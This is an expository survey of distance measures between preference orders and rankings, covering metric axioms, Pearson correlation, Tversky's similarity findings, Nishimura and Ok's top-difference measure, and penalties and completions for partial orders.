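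Sometimes a measure has to give zero for different inputs. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, changes none of the preferences it represents, even between gambles. The utilities (0, 1, 2) and (5, 8, 11) therefore represent the same preferences, but the Euclidean distance between them is about 12.4. In their 1998 paper *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, Ha and Haddawy (2013) consider first rescaling every function to run from 0 to 1, which turns both examples into (0, ½, 1). They call this ad hoc, since other scales would work equally well but give different distances between people whose preferences differ. They object to the footrule and the Euclidean distance on ranks for the same reason, because any increasing numbers could replace 1, 2, 3.

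A pseudometric lets us treat objects at distance zero from each other as one object. If d(x, y) = 0, the triangle inequality gives both d(x, z) ≤ d(y, z) and d(y, z) ≤ d(x, z) for any z, so x and y are equally far from everything else. Utility loss doesn't allow this. Fay is at distance 0.3 from Hana and Gus is at distance 0.75 from Hana, although the distance between Fay and Gus is zero. The measure therefore also breaks the triangle inequality, as Chajewska and colleagues acknowledge.

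### Symmetry

Fay loses 0.1 if she watches Hana's favourite, but Hana loses 0.5 if she watches Fay's. Chajewska and colleagues deliberately left the utility loss asymmetric, because one stored utility function will be used to advise many patients and the patients' loss is what matters.

They averaged the two directions because their clustering method repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, which needs one number per pair. The average of 0.3 doesn't show that most of the loss falls on Hana. Once the clusters are complete, the algorithm goes back to the one-way loss and picks the member whose best strategy causes the others the least total loss as the representative. Symmetry is therefore convenient for grouping people but unhelpful when one person advises another.

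### The triangle inequality

Squared rank differences break the triangle inequality even with three films, and the gap widens in longer lists. Moving the top film of ten to the bottom takes nine swaps of neighbours. Each swap adds 2, for a total of 18, but the squared rank differences between the original and final orders sum to 90.

This does no harm if the only task is to pick the closest candidate, because squaring the distances doesn't change which one is closest. It becomes a problem when someone uses two distances to draw a conclusion about a third. Solo (2019), in *Pearson Distance is not a Distance*, gives clustering as the main case. If X and Z are both close to Y, putting all three in one cluster makes sense only if X and Z are also close to each other, which the triangle inequality guarantees.

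It also gives a cheap way to find a fair consensus. Take m rankings x₁, …, xₘ, and let c be the ranking with the smallest total distance T from them. Suppose we use one of the original rankings, xⱼ, instead of c. By the triangle inequality, its distance from each xᵢ is at most d(xⱼ, c) + d(c, xᵢ). Adding these up over all i gives

total distance of xⱼ ≤ m · d(xⱼ, c) + T.

By symmetry, the average of d(xⱼ, c) over all the rankings is T/m, so the average of the right-hand side is T + T = 2T. A ranking picked at random from the group therefore has, on average, at most twice the smallest possible total. A random pick can exceed this bound, but the best of the original rankings is always within it. This shortcut is useful under the Kendall distance, where finding c is NP-hard.

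Utility loss has no such guarantee. Suppose ten people each value a different favourite film at 1, the same second choice at 0.9 and everything else at 0. Any two of them are at distance 1, so each has a total distance of 9 from the group. An outsider who values the shared second choice at 1 and the ten favourites at 0.9 is at distance 0.1 from each, a total of 1. Choosing a representative from inside the group, as Chajewska and colleagues do, can therefore make the total distance nine times as large as necessary.

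Another use is in searching for a user's closest match. Suppose a recommender has stored the distance from one reference user p to every candidate x. When a new user q arrives, the program computes d(q, p). The triangle inequality gives d(p, x) ≤ d(p, q) + d(q, x), and hence, by symmetry,

d(q, x) ≥ d(p, x) − d(q, p).

By symmetry and the triangle inequality, d(q, x) ≥ d(q, p) − d(p, x). Suppose a program is searching for the ranking closest to q and has already found one at Kendall distance 8. If q is at distance 30 from p and candidate x is at distance 12 from p, then x is at least 18 from q, and the program can skip x without comparing it with q. Van Dongen and Enright (2012), in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, mention search trees and faster clustering algorithms that rely on bounds of this kind.

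With squared rank differences, the same shortcut can discard the right answer. Suppose the new user's ranking is abcd and the reference user's is bcda, which are 12 apart. The candidate bcad is 2 from the reference, so by the shortcut it must be at least 12 − 2 = 10 from the new user. A program that had already found cbad, at 8 from the new user, would therefore skip bcad, which is actually at 6.

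Neither argument requires an order to be at distance zero from itself. In the consensus argument, the total for xⱼ includes its distance from itself, and the triangle inequality bounds that term like the others. If self-distances are zero, the factor improves slightly, from 2 to 2 − 2/m. The search bound does not use self-distances at all. A measure with positive self-distances can therefore support both uses if it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality.

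### Pearson's correlation

Pearson's coefficient r measures how closely two people's ratings, plotted against each other, follow a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect upward line and −1 for a perfect downward one. Since high values mean similarity, people who need a distance usually take 1 − r. The two measures, r and 1 − r, do not satisfy the same requirements.

| Requirement | r | 1 − r |
|---|---|---|
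| Non-negativity | fails, since r can be −1 | holds |
| Indistinguishability of identicals | fails, since identical ratings have r = 1 | holds |
| Distinguishability of non-identicals | fails, since r can be 0 | fails for ratings, holds for linear orders |
| Symmetry | holds | holds |
| Triangle inequality | fails | fails |

If one person rates three films 1, 2 and 3 and another rates them 3, 4 and 5, their Pearson correlation r is 1, so 1 − r is zero even though the ratings differ. That may be desirable if the second person is just more generous. But ratings of 1, 2 and 5 put the films in the same order and have r ≈ 0.96 with the first set, so 1 − r also depends on the spacing between ratings, which an order doesn't include. If either person gives every film the same rating, r is undefined.

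For three films ranked without ties, 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two sets of ranks, equals a quarter of the sum of the squared rank differences. This measure violates the triangle inequality. The distances from abc to bac and from bac to bca are 0.5 each, but the distance from abc to bca is 1.5, which is more than their sum.

Ha and Haddawy (2003) fault Pearson's coefficient, r, for failing indistinguishability of identicals and the triangle inequality. This is true of r itself, but r isn't meant as a distance. Of the two zero requirements, 1 − r satisfies indistinguishability of identicals and fails distinguishability of non-identicals. Ha and Haddawy may have confused the two names. *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II* (Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto 2013), a paper from 2001, describes the positive distance between identical incomplete orders as a failure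 of "distinguishability of non-identicals", while the 2003 paper correctly calls it a failure of "indistinguishability of identicals". The 2001 paper also lists Pearson's coefficient among the metrics on rankings.

Taking the square root of 1 − r restores the triangle inequality. If we shift and scale each person's ratings so that their mean is 0 and their squares add up to 1, the squared Euclidean distance between two people is 2(1 − r), so √(1 − r) is the Euclidean distance divided by √2. For the three films, the two steps now add up to 1.41, which is more than the direct distance of 1.22. Van Dongen and Enright explain that the square root of any metric is also a metric, as is any increasing function of a metric that starts at zero and curves downwards. Squaring curves upwards and can break the triangle inequality.

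Solo warns that without the triangle inequality, the third distance among three points could be arbitrarily large compared with the other two. For 1 − r, the third distance is never more than twice the sum of the other two, because the square root of 1 − r is a metric. In one of Solo's examples, two variables each have a correlation of 0.71 with a third but only 0.25 with each other, so the distances are 0.29, 0.29 and 0.75. The largest distance clearly exceeds the sum of the other two, which violates the triangle inequality, but the two variables are still fairly close.

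Recommender systems have a more serious problem, because they often compute r only over the items that both users have rated. If two users share only two films and neither user rates them equally, r can only be 1 or −1. Suppose Fay and Gus share two films and agree on them, Gus and Hana share two others and agree, and Fay and Hana share two more and disagree. The distances are 0, 0 and 2, which violate the triangle inequality, and taking a root cannot fix this. Researchers working on GroupLens, a recommender of news articles, reduced the effect by multiplying r by s/50 when two users shared only s articles and s was below 50. Ha and Haddawy report that this made the recommendations more accurate. But the scaling also gives a user with 20 ratings a correlation of only 0.4 with an exact copy, so the self-distance is 0.6.

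### Do people's judgments of similarity obey the requirements?

Psychologists often represent similar things as nearby points, which assumes that dissimilarity behaves like a metric. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) challenged three of the requirements on a metric. One of them implies that everything is equally similar to itself. This fails if similarity means the chance that people take one thing for another, because people recognize some pairs of identical stimuli as "the same" more reliably than others. In some experiments, they identify an object as a different one more often than as itself.

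His evidence against symmetry is more extensive. Of 69 students, 66 preferred to say that North Korea is similar to Red China rather than the reverse. Two groups of 77 then rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order of each pair reversed between groups, and average ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first. A perceptual task, which depends less on habits of speech, gave the same pattern. In that task, 32 people judged whether two briefly flashed letters were identical. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard letter contained all the lines of the other, as E contains those of F, and 12.4% of the time when the roles were reversed.

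Tversky argues against the triangle inequality with an example rather than an experiment. Jamaica resembles Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba resembled Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all. He concedes that this doesn't refute the inequality. If people's answers show only which pairs are more similar, adding a large enough constant to every distance between different objects makes the inequality hold without changing the order of the pairs. For instance, distances of 1, 1 and 3 violate it, but adding 1 to each gives 2, 2 and 4, which satisfy it.

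The example also changes the basis of comparison from geography to politics. The Kendall distance always compares the same pairs of items, so its basis can't change in this way. The basis does change for correlations over shared films, because each pair of users has a different set of films in common.

Tversky's own model helps to show where asymmetry could arise between preference orders. He describes objects a and b by sets of features A and B, and their similarity as

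S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A),

where f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. The first term covers the features that both have, and the other two cover those that only one has. Similarity is asymmetric if α and β differ and one object has more prominent features than the other. If the features are the ordered pairs in two preference relations, all equally prominent, then setting θ to 0 and the other weights to 1 gives the Kemeny distance with a minus sign.

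Two linear orders on the same items contain equally many pairs, so each lacks the same number of the other's pairs, and their similarity is symmetric whatever the weights. Incomplete orders can contain different numbers of pairs, so their similarity can be asymmetric. For example, abc contains the single pair in "a above b" and two more. A one-way count is useful for checking whether a full ranking fits a short record, and requiring symmetry would make it unsuitable for that purpose. The model also gives an object a similarity of θf(A) to itself, so with positive θ a fuller record is more similar to itself than a sparse one is to itself.

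Tversky regards symmetry as a useful approximation in many contexts, and expects it when people judge how similar two things are to each other rather than how similar one is to the other. His findings matter for a system that predicts which users people will call similar, but they are not an objection to a measure meant to count disagreements.

### Names for weaker requirements

Mathematicians have names for measures that meet only some of the requirements.

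| Name | Identical orders at zero | Different orders above zero | Symmetry | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pseudometric | yes | not required | yes | yes |
| Quasimetric | yes | yes | not required | yes |
| Metametric, or dislocated metric | not required | yes | yes | yes |
| Partial metric | not required | yes | yes | yes, in a stronger form |

A *metametric* gives zero only to identical orders but needn't give zero to all of them. A *partial metric*, which computer scientists devised for data that a program has only partly computed, adds some discipline to the self-distances. No order may be farther from itself than from another order. If d(x, x), d(x, y) and d(y, y) are all equal, x and y must be identical. The triangle inequality becomes

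d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z) − d(y, y),

so that the self-distance of the order in the middle doesn't count towards the length of the detour.

One partial metric on incomplete orders counts the pairs of items that two orders do not both rank in the same direction. On linear orders, it equals the Kendall distance. On three films, the order "a above b" leaves two pairs unranked, so it is at distance 2 from itself. It is also at distance 2 from abc, which is at distance 0 from itself. Any partial metric becomes an ordinary metric if we double the distance between x and y and subtract both self-distances. Here that gives 4 − 2 − 0 = 2, which is Bogart's distance between the two orders.

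The word "semimetric" has more than one meaning. Some authors use it for a measure that may break the triangle inequality but meets the other requirements. Others, including Nishimura and Ok, use it for a pseudometric as defined in the table, which must satisfy the triangle inequality but may give zero to different orders. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, avoid the word and use "distance measure" for a measure that meets every requirement except, possibly, the triangle inequality. By their definition, neither a pseudometric nor a metametric has to be a distance measure.

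## Comparing orders by the choices they produce

The Kemeny distance counts every disputed pair equally, wherever the two items stand in the rankings. Nishimura and Ok object that economists care about preferences mainly because preferences lead to choices. On their view, two people have similar preferences if they would choose the same things from most *menus*, meaning sets of at least two available options.

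Utility loss, the measure Chajewska and colleagues used for patients, also compares choices, but only from one menu, whereas Nishimura and Ok's measure covers every possible menu.

### Two cases against counting pairs

Suppose one person ranks five films abcde, a second ranks them bacde and a third ranks them abced. The second and third people each reverse one of the first person's pairs, so each is at Kemeny distance 2 from the first. But swapping a and b changes the choice from every menu that contains both. There are eight such menus, because each of the other three films may be present or absent. Swapping d and e changes the choice only from the menu {d, e}, since any larger menu with both films also contains a better one.

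Nishimura and Ok give an example from the 2020 US presidential election. Two Trump supporters who disagree only about the order of two minor candidates cast the same vote, but two voters who disagree only about the order of Trump and Biden, their top two choices, vote for different candidates. The Kemeny distance is 2 for both pairs of voters.

Their other case has four items. The orders abcd and adcb are at Kemeny distance 6 because they reverse three pairs, b with c, b with d, and c with d. The order abcd is also at distance 6 from that of someone who ranks nothing, which lacks all six pairs. Yet abcd and adcb lead to the same choice whenever a is available, and differ on only four menus. Someone who ranks nothing might choose anything from any menu, so the possible choices differ from those under abcd on all 11 menus.

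### The top-difference measure

Let M(S, A) be the set of possible choices from menu S under order A, meaning the items to which the person prefers nothing else on the menu. Nishimura and Ok's *top-difference measure* adds up, over all menus, the number of items that are possible choices under exactly one of the two orders:

D(A, B) = Σ |M(S, A) △ M(S, B)|, summed over all menus S,

where △ is the symmetric difference.

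| Orders compared | Kemeny distance | Menus on which choices differ | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| abcde and bacde | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| abcde and abced | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| abcd and adcb | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| abcd and no ranked pairs | 6 | 11 | 17 |

When two linear orders lead to different choices from a menu, that menu adds 2 to the distance, one for each choice. A person with the order abcd has one possible choice from each menu, while a person whose order ranks nothing could choose any item, so each menu adds one less than its number of items. The six menus of two items add 1 each, the four menus of three add 2 each, and the full menu adds 3, for a total of 17.

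For orders without ties, adding up only the menus of two items gives the Kemeny distance, since a reversed pair adds 2 and a pair that only one person ranks adds 1. The Kemeny distance and D therefore differ only because D also counts larger menus.

The value of 17 makes sense for a person who really might choose anything, but it is too high for someone who has a ranking that nobody recorded. The average D from abcd to a random linear order is about 12.8, so D puts the blank record farther from abcd than the average ranking it could stand for. Under the Kemeny distance, both numbers are 6.

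Computing D from its definition quickly becomes impractical, because 20 items have 1,048,555 menus. Nishimura and Ok found a formula with only one term per item. An item x is a possible choice from a menu when none of the items above x is on it. If u of the other n − 1 items are above x in order A, then x is a possible choice from 2ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵘ sets of items under A. Let v be the number of items above x in B, and w the number of other items that are above x in neither order. Then x is a possible choice under both orders from 2ʷ sets, and so

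D(A, B) = Σ (2ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵘ + 2ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵛ − 2 · 2ʷ), summed over all items x.

For Dora's abc and Emil's bca, film a adds 4 + 1 − 2 = 3, film b adds 2 + 4 − 4 = 2, and film c adds 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. The total is 6 because they choose differently from three of the four menus, and each of those menus is counted twice, once for each film chosen.

### How much each menu should count

On linear orders, D is one of Farnoud and Milenkovic's weighted Kendall distances. Swapping the items in places k and k + 1 of a list of n adds 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ to the distance, so each swap counts half as much as a swap one place higher. In a list of ten cities, swapping the top two adds 512, swapping the fourth and fifth adds 64, and swapping the last two adds 2. Farnoud and Milenkovic's example reduced the weight by only a tenth per place.

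The halving follows from counting all menus equally. Suppose each item is available with probability q, independently of the others. A swap of neighbours affects the choice only if both items are available and nothing above them is, so its weight is multiplied by 1 − q with each place down the order. When q is 1/2, all menus are equally likely and the weight halves each time. A factor of 0.9 suits someone who expects each city to be available only one time in ten. Someone who usually gets a favourite item should discount the lower places more steeply than D does.

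Klamler (2008), in *A distance measure for choice functions*, applied the same sum to choices directly, whether or not any preference order explains them, and argued that this is the only distance satisfying five axioms. That seemed to show that equal weights follow from general principles, but Carpentiere, Giarlotta and Watson (2024), in *Christian Klamler's "A distance measure for choice functions"*, found two mistakes. One is that Klamler's distance violates the axiom that adding the same items to two people's choices from a menu never changes the distance between them. If one person chooses {a, b} and the other {c, d}, the distance is 4. If both also choose b and c, their choices become {a, b, c} and {b, c, d}, and the distance drops to 2.

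The other mistake matters more here. Even after Carpentiere and colleagues repaired that axiom, infinitely many distances met all five axioms, because menus of different sizes could have different weights. To get a unique distance, they had to require that the smallest possible disagreement on any single menu be 1. This comes close to assuming that all menus count equally.

In *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance*, Aveni, Crippa and Principi (2024) let the weight of a menu depend on its size. They proved that if menus of three or more have any weight, some group of voters will have a candidate who beats every other head to head but isn't first in the ranking with the smallest total distance. Suppose three voters rank the candidates abc, three rank them cba and one ranks them bac. Candidate b beats both a and c by four votes to three, and the ranking with the smallest total Kemeny distance,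 bac, puts b first. Under D, the best ranking is abc, with a total of 28 against 30 for bac, because D counts the full menu as much as each pair and only one voter puts b first.

Finding the ranking with the smallest total D is NP-hard, as it is for the Kendall distance. But Aveni and colleagues' weighted footrule gives a ranking whose total D is at most 1.5 times the minimum. The ordinary footrule guarantees only a factor of 2 for the Kendall distance.

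### The axioms

Nishimura and Ok define D for any preferences without cycles, transitive or not, because every menu then has at least one possible choice. They show that D is the only pseudometric that meets four axioms.

- Additivity: if B is in between A and C, then D(A, C) = D(A, B) + D(B, C).
- Unit and neutrality: take an order that puts every other item above both a and b and ranks nothing else. Adding "a above b" to it changes it by a distance of 1, whichever two items a and b are.
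- Counting menus: adding or removing "a above b" in any order changes it by that basic distance times the number of menus on which the change makes a difference. These are the menus that contain a and b but nothing else above b.
- Strict preferences only: two orders with the same strict rankings are at distance zero.

"In between" has a narrower meaning here than in Kemeny and Snell's axioms. One moves from A towards C in steps. Each step adds a strict ranking that C contains or removes one that C lacks, but it may remove "a above b" only if everything that C puts above b is already above b.

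An example with three films, a, b and c, shows why. Let A contain only "a above b" and C only "c above b". From the full menu, both orders allow a and c but not b. Removing "a above b" from A first would leave an order that ranks nothing, which allows b from the full menu even though neither A nor C does. This empty order is at distance 2 from both A and C, so the two steps add up to 4, but D(A, C) is only 2. Adding "c above b" first and then removing "a above b" gives two steps of 1, which add up to D(A, C).

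Without the unit and neutrality axiom, the other three allow a family of measures that give some items more weight than others. A political analyst, for example, might weight major candidates more heavily than minor ones.

These axioms provide less independent support for D than Kemeny and Snell's do for the Kemeny distance. The menu axiom explicitly requires counting menus, and counting them equally, whereas none of Kemeny and Snell's axioms explicitly requires counting pairs. The axiom on strict preferences likewise assumes that the difference between indifference and incomparability doesn't matter.

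### Largest distances and Euclidean space

A value of D means little unless the reader knows the maximum possible value. Nishimura and Ok calculated this maximum for linear orders and for complete preferences, which may contain ties.

| Items | Linear orders | Complete preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22 | 26 |
| 5 | 52 | 70 |
| 6 | 114 | 178 |
| 10 | 2,026 | 5,058 |

For linear orders, the maximum distance is 2(2ⁿ − n − 1), reached by an order and its exact reverse, which differ on every menu. Ties can put two people even farther apart. With four items, the distance reaches its maximum of 26 when one person ties a and b at the top, followed by c and then d, and the other ties c and d at the top, followed by a and then b. Yet both agree that a is at least as good as b and that c is at least as good as d, and their Kemeny distance is 10, compared with 12 for exact opposites.

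This happens because D counts possible choices. The full menu adds 4 to D if one person might choose a or b and the other c or d. It adds only 2 if they have opposite linear orders, although in both cases they are certain to choose different items. D therefore exaggerates disagreements between people whose orders have many ties.

Many statistical methods, such as least squares, treat data as points in Euclidean space. Nishimura and Ok proved that no arrangement of such points reproduces D for all the partial orders on three or more items. With three films a, b and c, the empty order is at distance 3 from the order that puts both a and c above b. The order with only "a above b" and the order with only "c above b" are each at distance 2 from the empty order and 1 from the order that has both. Because 2 + 1 = 3, the two intermediate orders would have to lie on the straight line between the endpoints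 in Euclidean space, 2 units from the empty order, so they would be the same point. But D puts them at distance 2 from each other.

The Kemeny distance does not fit into Euclidean space, even for linear orders on three items, as Aveni and colleagues' proof shows. Nishimura and Ok remark that it does fit when there are no ties, but this is true of its square root instead. √D also fits into Euclidean space. If we list a 1 for each item a person might choose from each menu and a 0 for every other item on that menu, the squared Euclidean distance between two people's lists is D. Analysts who need Euclidean methods can therefore use √D.

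### Indifference and incomparability at distance zero

D is zero between universal indifference and universal incomparability, because they allow the same choices. It is also zero between the preferences of Anna, who puts a first and likes b and c equally, and Ben, who puts a first and can't compare b with c. D is therefore only a pseudometric on preferences that may contain both ties and incomparable pairs.

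D is a metric on complete preferences, where every unranked pair is a tie, and on partial orders without ties, where every unranked pair is incomparable. In both cases, the strict rankings determine the rest of the preference. D is also a metric on what economists call *regular* preferences, which can contain both ties and incomparable pairs. In a regular preference, two items are tied exactly when they have the same items above them and the same items below them. Ben's preferences aren't regular, because a is above both b and c and nothing is below either, but he doesn't treat b and c as tied.

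There is a good case for leaving Anna and Ben at distance zero. If they must choose from these three films, their possible choices are the same, so a forecaster would make the same predictions for both. Leaving them at zero also makes D usable with records where an unranked pair could be either a tie or an incomparability, since the distance is the same either way.

But choices can reveal the difference when there are more items to choose from. In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) challenged the common belief among economists that the preferences people's choices reveal must be complete. The standard theory of choice assumes the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that if a person might choose either b or c when both are available, then no menu containing both can have c as a possible choice but not b. Eliaz and Ok relaxed this axiom to allow for people who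 can't compare some options.

Suppose d, a slightly better cut of the documentary b, comes out. Ben prefers d to b but still can't compare either with the farce c. From {b, c, d} he might choose c or d but not b, which breaks the standard axiom. Anna likes b and c equally, so she prefers d to both and would choose only d. If both still put a first, D between them is now 2, with the menus {c, d} and {b, c, d} adding 1 each, even though their attitudes to b and c haven't changed. The zero for the original three films therefore depended on the list of films as well as on Anna's and Ben's preferences. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) extends Eliaz and Ok's method to people whose choices vary at random.

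The two states can also lead to different behaviour without any new item, because people can often put off a choice, and someone who can't compare the options might do so while someone who is indifferent has no reason to. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports an experiment in which some subjects could defer. Among subjects who were not fully rational, a model in which people choose an option only if it is better than all the others, and otherwise defer, usually explained behaviour better than the standard theory. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, combined free and forced choice and let subjects select several items from a menu, to separate strict preference, indifference and indecisiveness.

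Klamler's distance can use such data because it allows a person to choose nothing from a menu. If Anna would accept either b or c and Ben would take neither, the menu {b, c} adds 2. The distance also counts menus with a single item, which a person may take or leave. With four items, a person who accepts everything and a person who always defers are 32 apart, the largest possible distance, whereas D puts universal indifference and universal incomparability at distance zero. That zero is reasonable for predicting what people will take from a fixed list when they have to take something, but it poorly describes people who can walk away or whose list of options may grow.

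It also spoils one use Nishimura and Ok proposed for D, measuring how incomplete a preference is by its distance from the nearest complete one. Nishimura and Ok (2023) point out that an order that ranks nothing is at distance zero from universal indifference, which is a complete preference. The index would therefore give a totally indecisive person a score of 0. Someone who ranks three of four items in order but can't compare the fourth with any of them would score 3, and so appear less decisive. Abul Naga and Papi (2024), in *Measuring indecisiveness*, instead derive measures of decisiveness from their own axioms.

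The 2023 paper also proves that the nearest complete preference under D keeps the rankings a person has and fills the gaps with as many ties as those rankings allow. For example, if someone ranks bundles of goods only when one bundle contains the other, the nearest complete preference ranks bundles by how many goods they contain. Under the Kemeny distance, every way of filling the gaps without ties is equally near, so the distance can't be used to choose among them.

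Nishimura and Ok suggest that the nearest complete preference may be particularly useful when data are missing. Carla prefers one of the films b and c to the other, but she was never asked which. The nearest complete preference would record a tie, which is at distance 1 from her true ranking whichever film she prefers. A guess would be at distance 0 if right and 2 if wrong.

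## Partial orders: penalties for unranked pairs, and best and worst completions

A distance that counts pairs needs a rule for a pair that one person ranks and the other doesn't. One method assigns a penalty to such pairs. Another replaces each partial order with the set of its completions and measures the distance between the two sets. Both methods are simplest when the two orders cover the same items, as all the orders here do, and lists of different items raise additional problems.

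### A charge for pairs that only one person ranks

Fagin and colleagues introduced the charge for top k lists in 2003. Three years later Fagin and a slightly larger group defined it for weak orders, as Bansal and Fernández-Baca (2008) report in *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings*. Each pair of items adds

- 1 if the two orders rank it in opposite ways,
- p if only one of the orders ranks it,
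- 0 if both rank it the same way or neither ranks it.

The distance between two orders is D + pU, where D is the number of reversed pairs, U is the number of pairs that only one order ranks, and the *penalty parameter* p is a number from 0 to 1. The rule also works for partial orders. For example, the order that ranks only a above b is at distance 2p from Dora's abc, which agrees on that pair and ranks two more. It is at distance 1 + 2p from Emil's bca, which reverses a and b and ranks two more pairs.

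Two items are enough to show which values of p can give a metric. Going from "a above b" to the empty order costs p, and going from there to "b above a" costs p again. The direct distance is 1, so the triangle inequality requires

1 ≤ 2p.

This condition is also sufficient, however many items there are. A pair can be ranked one way, ranked the other way, or unranked. The distance between the two rankings is 1, and the distance from either ranking to unranked is p. If p is at least 1/2, none of these three distances is larger than the sum of the other two, so the triangle inequality holds for every pair. Summing over all pairs gives the inequality for whole orders. Two different orders differ on at least one pair, so their distance is above zero.

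| Value of p | Different orders above zero | Triangle inequality | Direct distance and detour for two items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fails | fails | 1 and 0 |
| Between 0 and 1/2, say 0.2 | holds | fails | 1 and 0.4 |
| 1/2 | holds | holds | 1 and 1 |
| Above 1/2, say 1 | holds | holds | 1 and 2 |

Fagin and colleagues call p = 0 the "optimistic" approach, because a pair counts only if the two orders are known to conflict. Applying the Kendall distance unchanged to incomplete orders has the same effect. According to *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019), an algorithm Knight published in 1966 treats ties this way. The results can be absurd. A user who has ranked nothing is at distance zero from everyone, so a recommender looking for the closest match would match every user with that empty account. The empty order would also be a perfect consensus for any group.

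Values between 0 and 1/2 reduce the problem without removing it. With ten films and p = 0.2, an empty record is at distance 9 from every linear order, while two linear orders are 22.5 apart on average. The empty account would still beat most real candidates. The failure of the triangle inequality is limited, though. If Kₚ is the distance with penalty p, and p is above 0 and at most 1/2, then

Kₚ ≤ D + ½U ≤ Kₚ/(2p).

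The middle expression is a metric, so Kₚ is within constant factors of a metric, which makes it a *near metric*. The distance between two orders is therefore never more than 1/(2p) times the total distance of a path through other orders. This factor is 2.5 for p = 0.2 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. At p = 0 there is no guarantee.

### Choosing a value above the threshold

With p = 1/2, the measure is half of Bogart's distance on partial orders and half of the Kemeny distance on weak orders, since both add 2 for a reversed pair and 1 for a pair that only one order ranks. The axioms behind those distances therefore support p = 1/2. Additivity alone requires this value, because the empty order on two items lies between the two possible rankings, so its distances to them, p each, must add up to the distance of 1 between the rankings.

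Fagin and colleagues give a different reason for counting an unranked pair as half a disagreement. If nobody knows whether the missing ranking would agree with the other person's, half is a "neutral" penalty. A record that ranks none of ten films is then 22.5 from every linear order, which is also the average distance between two linear orders, so it is neither a good match nor a poor one.

Some researchers prefer p = 1. *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026) uses it, following earlier work by Brancotte and colleagues. Every pair on which two orders differ then counts the same. This is defensible if a tie is a definite judgment that the two items are equal. It is much less defensible if a pair is unranked because nobody asked about it, since an empty record is then as far from Dora's ranking as the exact reverse of that ranking.

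The choice can also change a group's decision. Suppose 40 of 100 voters put a above b, 35 put b above a and 25 tie them. The total distances from the voters are as follows.

| Group's ranking | p = 1/2 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a above b | 47.5 | 60 |
| b above a | 52.5 | 65 |
| a and b tied | 37.5 | 75 |

The consensus is a tie when p = 1/2 and "a above b" when p = 1. With two items and p = 1, the consensus is always the most common judgment, even if most voters don't share it. With p = 1/2, the consensus is a tie whenever the difference between the numbers of voters who prefer each item is smaller than the number who tie them.

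A value above 1 would still give a metric, but leaving a pair unranked would then count as a bigger disagreement than ranking it the opposite way, which is hard to justify.

### Separate charges for ties and incomparability

A single penalty treats Anna, who likes b and c equally, the same as Ben, who can't compare them. For orders that record the difference, the schemes of Cook and colleagues and of Roy and Slowinski use separate penalties. Roy and Slowinski also worked out the whole range of penalties a reasonable scheme could use.

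On a scale where a reversed pair costs 1, they put a tie halfway between the two rankings, at 1/2 from each. Let r be the charge when one order ranks a pair and the other calls it incomparable, and let t be the charge when one order ties it and the other calls it incomparable. Their conditions come to

max(½, t) ≤ r ≤ min(1, ½ + t).

The same two-item argument as before, with incomparability in the middle, requires r to be at least ½. The limit of ½ + t follows from the triangle inequality for a detour through a tie. The other two limits reflect Roy and Slowinski's judgments about meaning. They held that no disagreement is worse than a reversal, and that incomparability is no farther from a tie than from a ranking.

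Cook and colleagues' penalties, t = r = 1/2, are on the edge of this range, and Roy and Slowinski's own, t = 1/2 and r = 3/4, are inside it. Some authors treat incomparability as indifference, which sets t to zero. The conditions then require r = 1/2, which leaves the single penalty p = 1/2.

Roy and Slowinski also argued that a distance should depend on where the two orders come from. Their priority list for the water supply used social and economic criteria, while their construction plans used technical ones. On their scale, where a reversed pair adds 4 and the largest possible distance is 180, the nine plans were at distances of 87 to 119 from the priority list. The closest plan was the most expensive both to build and to run, and the farthest was the cheapest to build. They used a method that weighs several criteria to choose between the plans.

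### The nearest completions

The second method needs no charges. The *nearest-completion distance* between orders A and B is the smallest Kendall distance between any completion of A and any completion of B:

N(A, B) = min K(x, y), over completions x of A and y of B.

Brandenburg and colleagues assume that voters accept, without penalty, any ranking that doesn't contradict their preferences. This is sensible for someone who is truly indifferent. Anna has no complaint if a group adopts either abc or acb, and both are at distance zero from her order under N.

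As a distance between two people, N has the same faults as p = 0. Two orders are at distance zero whenever they share a completion. Every linear order is a completion of the empty order, so the empty order is at distance zero from every order. The triangle inequality also fails, because abc and cba are 3 apart but both are at distance zero from the empty order.

On weak orders, N is the number of reversed pairs, because each person's ties can be broken to match the other's ranking. On other partial orders, N can be larger. For example, the order "a above b" conflicts with Emil's bca on only one pair. But reversing only that pair in bca would put a above b, b above c and c above a, which is a cycle. The nearest completions, abc and cab, both reverse two pairs, so N is 2.

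### The Hausdorff distance

To find the *Hausdorff distance*, one takes each completion of A, finds how far it is from the nearest completion of B, and keeps the largest of these numbers. One then does the same from B to A and takes the larger of the two results:

H(A, B) = max{ maxₓ minᵧ K(x, y), maxᵧ minₓ K(x, y) },

where x again runs over the completions of A and y over those of B. In Fagin and colleagues' explanation, two sets are within Hausdorff distance s of each other exactly when every member of each set is within s of some member of the other.

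Suppose a and b are tied above c in A, and b and c are tied below a in B. The completions of A are abc and bac, and those of B are abc and acb. Both sets include abc, so the nearest-completion distance is 0. But bac is at distance 1 from the nearest completion of B, and acb is at distance 1 from the nearest completion of A, so the Hausdorff distance is 1.

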